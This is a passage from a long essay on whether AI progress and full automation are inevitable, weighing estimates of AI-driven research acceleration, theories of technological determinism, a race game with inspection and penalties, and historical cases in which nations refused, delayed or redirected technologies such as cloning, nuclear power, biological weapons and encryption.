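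In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more computing power. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Software research needs labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers does not change, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress would take four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

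Cotra thinks this could compound very quickly, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same calculation, if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new, faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing return has yet appeared. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that finding largely on trust as well.

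*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of notes, suggests that the doubling may reflect a one-off improvement rather than the start of a self-reinforcing process. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain that speed-up. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025, so it may have had the same improvement a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise finds that reasoning models seem to have driven the recent acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability.

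That explanation fits the public scores well, and it would also explain why METR's figure is lower when other companies are included. It fits less well with what Anthropic's staff say about their own work, and METR had seen private evidence when it credited most of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic's pace doubles again without another change in training method, the explanation will look much weaker.

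### How strong the loop is

Six weeks before METR's report, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI already helps to improve itself, but denied that this would lead to runaway improvement. Naam estimates that even with research fully automated, the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

How much AI speeds up its own progress depends on how large a further improvement each improvement causes. Suppose each one causes another that is one-fifth as large. An initial gain of 10 units leads to another 2, then 0.4, then 0.08, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If each improvement instead caused another of equal size, the gains would continue indefinitely, and if it caused a larger one, they would keep growing. Weak feedback makes progress faster, but people still need to keep adding money, chips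 and ideas to sustain it.

Naam argued partly that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR has now found some, at least at one company. But METR measured how fast test scores rose over a year, while Naam was estimating whether acceleration could continue without a growing supply of outside resources. Progress could double in speed and then stay at that rate. Naam also argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest, and METR agrees that the link between its scores and wider abilities is uncertain. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

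In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin questions how far fast progress in computing spreads to other fields, reposting his 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil. The book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather, although he could download shelves of books in minutes. He thought that people who work with computers mistake the speed of their own field for the speed of technology in general. His contrast with computing was fair for transport in 2005, but it fits the years since less well, because batteries and solar panels have improved enormously and he now expects AI to transform coding and mathematics.

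Quiggin makes a separate economic argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), about the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how much more of it people buy as its price falls. If the price falls by 99 per cent and the elasticity is 1, people buy 100 times as much and spend the same amount. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 1,000 times as much and spend ten times as much, so computing takes up a growing part of the economy. If it is 0.5, they buy only ten times as much and spend a tenth of what they did before. Quiggin says the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which has kept computing's share of the economy roughly constant. He thinks AI is somewhat more likely to transform a few fields than to take over the economy, but that nobody can be certain.

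Farming has already gone through the third kind of change. American farms produce several times as much as they did a century ago, but people can eat only so much, and farming now accounts for about 1 per cent of the American economy.

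## Competition and the belief that development cannot be stopped

Farming became a small part of the American economy without anyone deciding that it should. Farmers bought tractors or better seed to cut costs or grow more, and the first ones to do so earned more. Once most farmers had followed, larger harvests pushed prices down, and anyone who kept to the old methods could no longer cover the bills. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane called this a treadmill in 1958. The overall result came from many farmers' separate choices, and no single farmer could have prevented it by continuing to farm with horses.

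The inevitability claim is easier to believe in this form, because it does not require anyone to be a puppet.

### Ellul, Winner and Hughes

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), extended the idea to nearly all of modern life. By "technique" he meant efficient methods of every kind, including those of administrators, teachers and propagandists as well as engineers. He compared choosing between two methods to choosing between 3 and 4, where 4 is larger and no one can change that. He argued that people who always take the more efficient method are only recording a result, which a machine could do for them.

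Ellul also thought that technique drives its own growth, which he called self-augmentation. New methods combine with old ones and create problems that only more technique can solve. Waste-disposal units in kitchen sinks pollute the rivers, for example, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. His two laws are that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it tends to grow geometrically. Technical progress still needs people, but "literally anyone can do the job" with the right training. Ellul thought that people and countries could keep their traditional methods, but that they would lose to those that gave them up.

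Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 works only when everyone agrees on what to measure. One operation may give a patient two more years of life and another may give one year with much less pain, and arithmetic cannot show which is better. Ellul answers that someone who gives up an excellent method has merely found it less efficient from another point of view. But if every reason counts as efficiency, no choice could be evidence against his claim.

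The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), thought Ellul had several facts wrong but had seen something important. Winner pointed out that self-augmentation requires people willing to seek out and use new techniques, organisations to carry on the work in technical fields, and existing techniques to combine. The first two depend on people, so they could change. Winner doubted that "determinism" was the right word for technology that seems to have escaped control. He suggested "technological drift", in which many innovations interact in ways nobody foresaw.

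Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile for fishing trips, and the herders adopted it in the 1960s. They could now round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to the animals, which became wild again. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford the machines and their upkeep sold their animals, and a highly egalitarian society soon became clearly unequal. The Skolts had chosen faster herding, but Winner argues that they only adapted to its other consequences.

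The snowmobile case is good evidence that people fail to foresee how a technology will affect them. It is weaker evidence that they cannot control the technology, since a small community that had foreseen the effects might have limited the number of snowmobiles. Winner would reply that people usually learn they are among the losers when it is too late to organise.

Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, thought that people have considerable control over a technology early on and less later. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that technology develops under social pressures as well as technical possibilities, rather than driving itself. As a system grows, it acquires expensive equipment, along with trained engineers, lenders and customers who stand to lose if it changes direction. Hughes called this "technological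 momentum". In an interview from the 1980s, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he gave the example of General Motors, whose inventors mostly made minor adjustments to a car whose development was already on a set course. He also described how English local governments kept out large regional power networks for many years.

Momentum can push people towards choices they would once have avoided. In a 1969 article, Hughes described how the German chemical company IG Farben developed great skill in high-pressure chemistry, first to make ammonia and then methanol. In the 1920s it used that skill to make petrol from coal, but the petrol could not compete after oil prices collapsed. In December 1933 the company signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed it a price. Hughes thought that the investment in plant and expertise had helped draw the company towards the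 regime. Its managers could have written off the plant, but at a heavy cost. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, likewise denies that technology is fate but adds that people are clearly not free to make whatever they like.

Hughes also noticed the process that Ellul called self-augmentation. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he explains that iron hulls and electric motors disturbed ships' magnetic compasses at a time when longer-range guns were making errors in direction more serious. Inventors therefore worked on a compass that did not use magnetism, and by the eve of the First World War several, including the American Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass. Ellul would agree with this much, but Hughes adds that the inventors could afford the work because of an arms race, whereas in Ellul's account the previous state of technique is enough to explain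 the next.

### Dafoe on competition between groups

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that rivalry drives the adoption of technology, a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. In this theory, groups that decline a useful technology lose to groups that adopt it. Their rivals may conquer them, take their customers or frighten them into copying. Over time, nearly all the surviving groups use the technology, though nobody planned this, much as natural selection made gazelles fast without anyone breeding them for speed.

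Japan, for example, copied the Western powers out of fear. It had kept out most foreigners for two centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853. Within twenty years it had a new government, a conscript army and its first railway. Many Japanese opposed these changes, and some samurai later fought the new army and lost.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they study history at different scales. A historian closely studying one town or decade finds bargaining, accident and choice. Over centuries and continents, competition removes many of the groups that chose differently. Hughes's English councils fit this pattern well. They held off the large networks, but in the 1920s a government committee found that Britain used little electricity compared with its industrial rivals, and Parliament created a national grid in 1926.

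Competition favours only what helps a group to win. It does not determine details that don't affect who wins, such as the width of a country's railway tracks. Nor does it favour something just because it makes life better. Farming could spread because farmers outnumbered foragers, even where it left the farmers shorter and sicker. Competition also pushes a group to develop a technology only if a rival might develop it. If every group that could develop it had agreed not to, and could check that the others complied, none would lose out to a competitor by holding back.

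### A race between two parties

A simple game shows how much depends on that last condition. Two rivals, A and B, can each hold back or race to develop a dangerous technology. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each. Both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back, but either would get only 1 by stopping alone.

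Suppose that inspectors detect anyone who races, and a penalty lowers the racer's payoff by 2. If B holds back, A now gets 2 by racing instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and 1 by holding back. Holding back is now A's best choice whatever B does. The technology is the same, so the race was inevitable only without verification and penalties.

The inspectors can deter racing even if they miss some violations. A party gains 1 by racing, so a penalty deters it if the chance of detection times the size of the penalty is more than 1. The inspectors therefore have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, but only just over a tenth if it is 10.

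But someone has to impose the penalty, and there may be no authority above two great powers. Suppose that only the other party can punish a racer, and does so only if it has held back itself. A lone racer then gets 2, the same as each party still gets when both race. A now does best by doing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. If A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will hold back, it can expect 1 + 2*q* from holding back and 2 from racing, so it should hold back only if *q* is more than one half. In this version, two parties that would both gladly have stopped can end up racing because each expects the other to race.

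Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter helped start an American project to beat Germany to the weapon, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The Americans had reason to fear one, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and nobody could inspect their laboratories.

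The game also assumes that both parties would rather hold back together than race together. Barnett and colleagues would reject the game's numbers, since they expect automation to make nearly everyone better off. If racing together were worth 5 to each party, both would race and there would be no dilemma. A party that expected to lose control of what it built might value racing alone at 0, and would then hold back if its rival did, even without a penalty. People can also want to build something for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Winner quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had doubts about the hydrogen bomb until he saw the 1951 design, which he called "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

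### Whether full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to work. They accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, but expect machines that replace workers to be far more competitive in the end. A vacuum cleaner, for example, makes a cleaner faster, but each room still needs a person in it. With fully autonomous robots, a company could build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same logic applies to virtually every job, and that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind.

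In an invented example, a cleaner earns £15 an hour and cleans three rooms in that time, so the labour costs £5 a room. If a robot cleans a room for £2, the cleaner has to work two and a half times as fast or accept £6 an hour to match it. Better tools may help for a while, but as robots get cheaper the cleaner has to keep getting faster. The argument is hard to reject where a machine can do the whole job as well for less and customers do not care who does it.

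It is less clear that competition leaves governments no choice. A tax of £4 a room on robots would make the cleaner cheaper again. A hotel in Leeds rarely competes for guests with one in Osaka, so Britain could keep such a tax for a long time, though visitors would pay more. Protecting programmers this way would be much harder, because customers can buy software from anywhere. Keeping people in jobs that decide who wins a war would be hardest of all. Barnett and colleagues treat all three as one case, but Dafoe's mechanism suggests that the pressure to automate should vary greatly with how directly a technology's users compete.

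Drago repeats his charge that the thesis is unfalsifiable, this time because Mechanize narrows it halfway through to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. If people have held back a technology, such as human cloning, Barnett and colleagues can always reply that its advantages were not quick enough. This is a fair complaint about their use of history but less fair about AI, because they have predicted that AI's advantage will be decisive, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

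Drago also thinks that tools that help people work might outcompete automation. People whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them employable, and there are more such people than there are companies buying automation. More customers would mean faster improvement, as happened with solar panels. He suggests AI systems that each serve one person and learn what that person knows, and powerful but narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He admits that these tools may not stay competitive at every task forever.

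The market for such tools probably exists, but it may not hold back automation. Many assistants and autonomous agents run on the same general-purpose models, so money spent on assistants also improves agents. Drago could also say in 2025 that agents were still clumsy and aids were more useful, but agents have improved greatly since then. His point about timing has held up better. People need incomes to pay for tools that help them, so if they can redirect AI in this way at all, it will be easier now than after many of them have lost their jobs.

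Jan Kulveit, a researcher who helped to develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, criticised Mechanize for leaving out the possibility that humanity gets better at acting together. Humanity coordinates badly at present, he wrote, but a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose its path through the tech tree. He noted that Barnett had suggested in 2023 that people might use AI to foresee a loss of human control and avoid it. In terms of the game, Kulveit argues that the payoffs can change, because people can build better means of inspection and enforcement. This is a good answer to the claim that no choice is possible, but it does not show that those means will arrive in time. The same advances in AI that might help countries to check on one another also make cheating more rewarding.

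### "It will happen anyway"

People who work on a technology they have doubts about often say that it will happen anyway, so they may as well be the ones to do it. The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will develop the technology even if I refuse.
2. My refusal would not change when it arrives or what form it takes.
3. If my refusal would change nothing, I am not responsible for the result.

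The physicist Werner Heisenberg defended a version of this belief in August 1945, when he and other German scientists in Allied captivity heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. According to his later account, which Winner quotes, Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, was so distressed that the others feared he might harm himself. Heisenberg argued that the individual is replaceable. If Einstein had not found relativity, Poincaré or Lorentz might have, and if Hahn had not found fission, Fermi or Joliot might have "hit upon it a few years later".

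If one team gives up a famous goal that many well-funded teams are pursuing, another will quite likely reach it eventually. This is much less likely for an ordinary research project, since the studies Clancy reviews found that only about 3 per cent have a duplicate. Anyone who argues that somebody else will eventually do the work should be able to identify who would do it.

Even if someone else is certain to make a discovery, they may make it later, and Heisenberg's own example shows why that matters. The United States bombed Hiroshima six years and eight months after the discovery of fission in December 1938. If Fermi or Joliot had discovered fission three years later and everything else had taken as long, the first bomb would have been ready in August 1948, after the war. That would certainly have been different for the people of Hiroshima, but nobody can know whether it would have been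 better overall, because the first nuclear powers might then have been the United States and the Soviet Union in the middle of the Cold War.

Most people have far less influence than Hahn, but they may still have some. If a thousand researchers together bring a technology forward by two years, each accounts for about seventeen and a half hours on average. If the technology saves or takes a thousand lives a day, each researcher's share is about 730 lives saved or lost. Some researchers also matter much more than the average. Drago mentions reports that Meta offered a single AI researcher a billion dollars and added another half a billion after the researcher refused. Companies do not usually pay such sums for somebody they can easily replace, which suggests that some researchers are less replaceable than Ellul thought.

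The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about what form the technology would take. In 1947, in a passage Winner quotes, he wrote that scientists who suppressed the new techniques would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This can be a good reason to take part, but it contradicts the second premise. If it matters whether responsible people do the work, individuals affect the result and can be responsible for it. Wiener acted on that view in a letter, published in The Atlantic the same year, in which he refused to send a paper of his to an engineer working on guided missiles.

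Barnett and colleagues do not accept the second premise either. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, which implies that people can change the timing. So they cannot excuse their work by saying it makes no difference, and they need the benefit claim to show that hastening automation does good.

People are responsible for what they do even when refusing would change nothing. If ten people are ready to rob a house, the one who robs it is still a thief. Otherwise, no one would be guilty of a crime that enough people were willing to commit. Heisenberg made the more limited claim that a discoverer bears no greater responsibility than others who might have made the same discovery. That seems reasonable for Hahn, who could not have known in 1938 what others would do with fission, but it does not excuse someone who can see what the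 work is for.

The philosopher Bernard Williams posed a hard version of the problem in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges only by results should tell George to take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George doing the work himself. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project after learning that Germany had no serious programme. Historians have not found that his departure delayed the bomb, but few people would say he had no reason to leave.

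### Belief as a cause

A forecast can help make itself come true. New chips depend on lenses, chemicals, machines and design software from many companies, and each of these is of little use until the others are ready. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry published roadmaps, and later international ones, that set out how small components should be by a given year and which problems engineers had to solve first. The roadmaps took their pace from Moore's law, so the law served partly as a plan. With a roadmap, a company could spend heavily on a tool that nobody needed yet, because it expected the rest of the industry to need it on schedule.

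Shared expectations cannot overcome physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but they grew too hot, and speeds have levelled off at around half that. A self-fulfilling forecast also doesn't support the full claim that development is inevitable. If chips improved on schedule partly because everyone believed they would, they might have improved more slowly if people had stopped believing it.

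AI may benefit from similar expectations. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories reinforce themselves. Investors want returns and governments have to keep their promises, so both keep spending. The four countries still pursued different kinds of AI policy, which suggests that the belief that AI is inevitable influences how much they spend more than what they spend it on.

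Critics add that the belief is useful to people with something to sell. Drago calls inevitability Mechanize's most effective recruiting tactic, and remarks that Marx and Calvin also worked hard to persuade people of what they thought was bound to happen. This is less contradictory than it seems, because someone can be certain that an outcome will happen but not when. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech-driven futures in a UNESCO think-piece* (2026), Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue more broadly that power over technology lies mostly with interests for whom "the appearance of technology determinism is convenient". People who think nobody is choosing the direction of technology will not ask for a vote on it.

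Many people with no technology to sell also believe that its development cannot be stopped. Technology and Society finds this assumption in Senator Bernie Sanders, a fierce critic of the technology companies, who speaks of AI as a force acting on Americans and proposes a 32-hour work week to cope with it. Dotson (2015) traces such beliefs partly to the constraints of daily life. Someone who cannot apply for a job or see a doctor without a smartphone has good reason to think smartphones are unavoidable, whatever the manufacturers say.

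Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism among AI's opponents as well as its promoters. Their examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. This applies the word too broadly, because the institute calls for an international halt, which would be pointless if it thought nobody could stop the technology.

Like Sorel's charge against the bourgeoisie, evidence that a speaker has an interest in a claim does not show that the claim is false. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by advertising for engineers, and Drago's company is building the kind of AI he recommends, but either could still be right. The best independent evidence on whether people can stop a technology is the record of past attempts.

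## Refusing, delaying and redirecting a technology

Technological restraint is a decision, lasting or temporary, not to develop or deploy a technology that appears feasible. More often, governments allow a technology but limit how people use it, as they do with morphine and explosives, or they redirect effort by funding a substitute. A short delay disproves only the strictest version of the inevitability claim, that nobody can change even when a technology arrives. A lasting refusal counts against the whole claim, provided the technology would have worked and somebody wanted it.

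### Maas's candidate cases

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many still need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) contains a sample. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. For centuries, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

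One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they did not work or were unprofitable. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles soon did its job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries were also heavy and ran down quickly. Such cases fit the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect people to drop whatever is inefficient.

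Maas agrees that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of the cases, but thinks people accept that explanation too readily. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed better than the machines that nobody built. When a state gives up a weapon out of caution, later observers tend to assume that the weapon could never have worked. Maas finds that officials sometimes acted out of concern about risks, treaties or public opinion, and sometimes because of conflicts among themselves.

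This is a good reason to look at the cases one by one, but the total of 160 cannot show how often restraint succeeds because, like Merton's list of shared discoveries, it has no denominator.

### Cloning and recombinant DNA

Human reproductive cloning is probably feasible. In 1996 Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Researchers in Oregon cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, from 79 embryos implanted in surrogates. About thirty years after Dolly, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

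Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, because the Senate could not agree on whether to ban research on cloned embryos as well. Scientists' revulsion at the risk to the child, and the Food and Drug Administration's claim that anyone who tried would need its permission, have been enough to prevent it there. Cloning is a real case of restraint, but an easy one, because few people wanted it in the first place. A couple who cannot conceive can usually turn to fertility treatment or a donor, and a dictator who wanted to copy a talented general would have to wait decades for the copy to grow up.

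A norm of this kind can also hold after someone breaks it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and clinics did not take up the practice.

Recombinant DNA was far more useful. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers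 had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The general pause lasted seven months. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg had feared. By 1978 bacteria were making human insulin. Asilomar succeeded as a delay followed by limits on use, and nobody there was trying to refuse the technology. The conditions were also unusually good, because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants that a government could withdraw, and companies had hardly begun to invest.

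### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power stopped spreading in the United States even though it was useful and already worked. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for about thirty years. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries resisting nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, with the deaths presumably caused by coal smoke. It dates the resistance from 1964, when opponents defeated a proposed plant at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas Fault. Local campaigns then grew into a national movement, and accidents strengthened it.

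The best-known American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island, happened in March 1979, after utilities had stopped ordering new reactors. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but it grew less than half as fast after the oil shock of 1973, so utilities needed fewer power stations. Reactors finished in the 1980s also cost several times as much to build, after inflation, as those finished around 1970. The effects of economics and opposition are hard to separate, because some of the extra cost came from safety rules that opponents had demanded and lawsuits they had filed. France faced the same oil shock and built more than fifty reactors, so neither physics nor economics alone determined the American result.

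Utilities could give up new reactors because coal and gas produced the same electricity. They also kept the old ones, which still supply nearly a fifth of the country's power. The two new reactors that a Georgia utility finished in 2023 and 2024 cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. A country that stops building something for a generation may find it hard to start again.

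### Biological weapons and Soviet cheating

By the late 1960s the United States had tested biological weapons over large areas of the Pacific and had good reason to think they would work. President Nixon ended the programme in November 1969. His advisers argued that the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and that developing cheap germ weapons would mainly teach poorer states how to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing or possessing such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

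The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

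The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its most important members, for almost two decades. American restraint has nonetheless lasted more than fifty years. The United States could tolerate being deceived because its nuclear arsenal remained a deterrent even if the Soviets led in germ weapons. Without that arsenal, a discovery of cheating like the one in 1989 might well have restarted the arms race.

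### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. Gunners helped win the wars that unified the country. Yet when American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks of much the same design. Maas lists this case as a 250-year ban on firearms.

That description draws heavily on Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which argued that the Japanese chose to return to the sword. Perrin thought that the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, sharply reduced production by licensing gunsmiths. Later historians, including David Howell, have shown that there was no general ban. The shoguns registered guns and restricted their use, but farmers kept many to frighten or shoot the boar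 and deer that ate their crops.

The critics have the stronger argument. Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, so its rulers had little reason to improve their weapons and a strong reason to keep them away from rebels. The case is good evidence that a government can limit the use of a technology and that development can stall for two centuries. It does little to show that a country can give up a weapon it needs, because the shoguns had no foreign enemy at the time and Japan rearmed within a generation once one appeared.

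### Bans that failed

The Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books from 1559 to 1966. The Church forbade Galileo to publish, but a printer in Protestant Leiden brought out his last major book in 1638. Condorcet was right that censorship fails if printing stays free in one place, at least where readers can smuggle books. But censors still limited what people could safely print and own in particular countries, sometimes for generations. Printing in Arabic script began in Istanbul only in the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians dispute how much a ban contributed to the delay.

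Britain tried to keep its textile machines to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting the export of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in Derbyshire, memorised its machines, sailed to America in 1789 posing as a farm worker, and had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island the next year. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), people regularly smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and by the 1840s the bans seemed futile. The paper concludes that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. It also predicts that regulation will delay the economic effects of AI, but probably not for several decades.

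In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1995 his supporters printed the code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. American companies had to limit the browsers they sold to foreigners to 40-bit keys. A French student broke one of these keys in eight days. Every extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers about 1,400 years (8 days × 2¹⁶). Online shops needed keys that criminals could not break, and companies abroad were ready to supply them. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. For most of a decade, the controls had left ordinary foreign customers with weak security without preventing anyone determined to get strong encryption from doing so.

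### Quick, large advantages without substitutes

Barnett and colleagues say that people cannot hold back a technology that gives quick and overwhelming advantages. These cases fit that rule fairly well, especially if the rule also requires that the technology have no good substitute.

| Technology | Quick, large gain for an adopter | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No | Fertility treatment | No confirmed case in about 30 years |
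| Recombinant DNA | Large but not quick | None | Seven-month pause, then limits |
| US nuclear power | No | Coal and gas | Almost no new reactors for decades |
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | US restraint, Soviet cheating |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Not in peacetime | Swords and bows | Limits for over two centuries |
| Printing | Yes | None | Censorship leaked |
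| Textile machines | Yes | None | Smuggling, then repeal |
| Strong encryption | Yes | None | Controls mostly gone by 2000 |

Nuclear weapons fit the pattern too, if an ally's protection counts as a substitute for them. Sweden and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes, and both could hope for American protection. North Korea, which had no ally it trusted that much, built nuclear weapons.

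Vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, do not fit this rule. AI Impacts estimates that using them against COVID-19 would have been worth trillions of dollars and saved hundreds of thousands of lives, because they can produce results in weeks rather than months. Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial in 2021, after vaccines were already in use. AI Impacts blames the incentives of ethics committees, which face criticism if a volunteer dies but not if thousands of strangers die during a delay. The estimate may be too high, because ordinary trials in 2020 were fast and companies would still have had to manufacture the doses. But the case suggests that a huge benefit to society does not compel anyone to act unless the people who decide receive some of it. The rule works best when the people who gain can act without permission, as Slater could.

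To answer Drago's charge that the rule is unfalsifiable, someone has to estimate a technology's advantage before knowing the outcome. That advantage can also change, as it did with chlorofluorocarbons. In the 1980s manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans, and scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, chemical companies developed replacements, and countries have since phased out nearly all production. A ban alone might have failed, as Britain's machinery laws did, but the replacement coolants worked as well, so most people had little reason to smuggle the old ones.

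### Renewable energy and differential development

Governments did the same for fossil fuels on a much larger scale, mostly by paying for the substitute first. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the price of ordinary power, for twenty years. The price of panels has tended to fall by about 20 per cent every time the total number ever made doubles, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Early purchases therefore helped lower the price for later buyers. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that power from new large solar farms cost more than 40 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 4 in 2024. The cost of onshore wind power fell from about 11 cents to a little over 3 in the same period.

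This is the best example of people deliberately redirecting a technology. But it took decades, and the world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024 because demand for energy also grew. A substitute makes it easier to give up the older technology, but people still have to choose to do so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general policy of this kind, which he called differential technological development. It means speeding up protective technologies while slowing down hazardous ones. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve. Speeding up the defence or delaying the danger by two years would close the gap without stopping the dangerous technology for good. Bostrom expected that people would eventually develop every important capability if research continued, and thought this made the order of arrival more important. People who accept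 much of the inevitability claim can therefore still support his policy, as long as they reject the idea that inventions must come in a fixed order.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A program that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them, depending on who runs it first. The policy also works badly when the defence depends on the hazard. Many AI safety researchers want powerful models to study, but they also worry about such models being built.

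### The attempt to slow frontier AI

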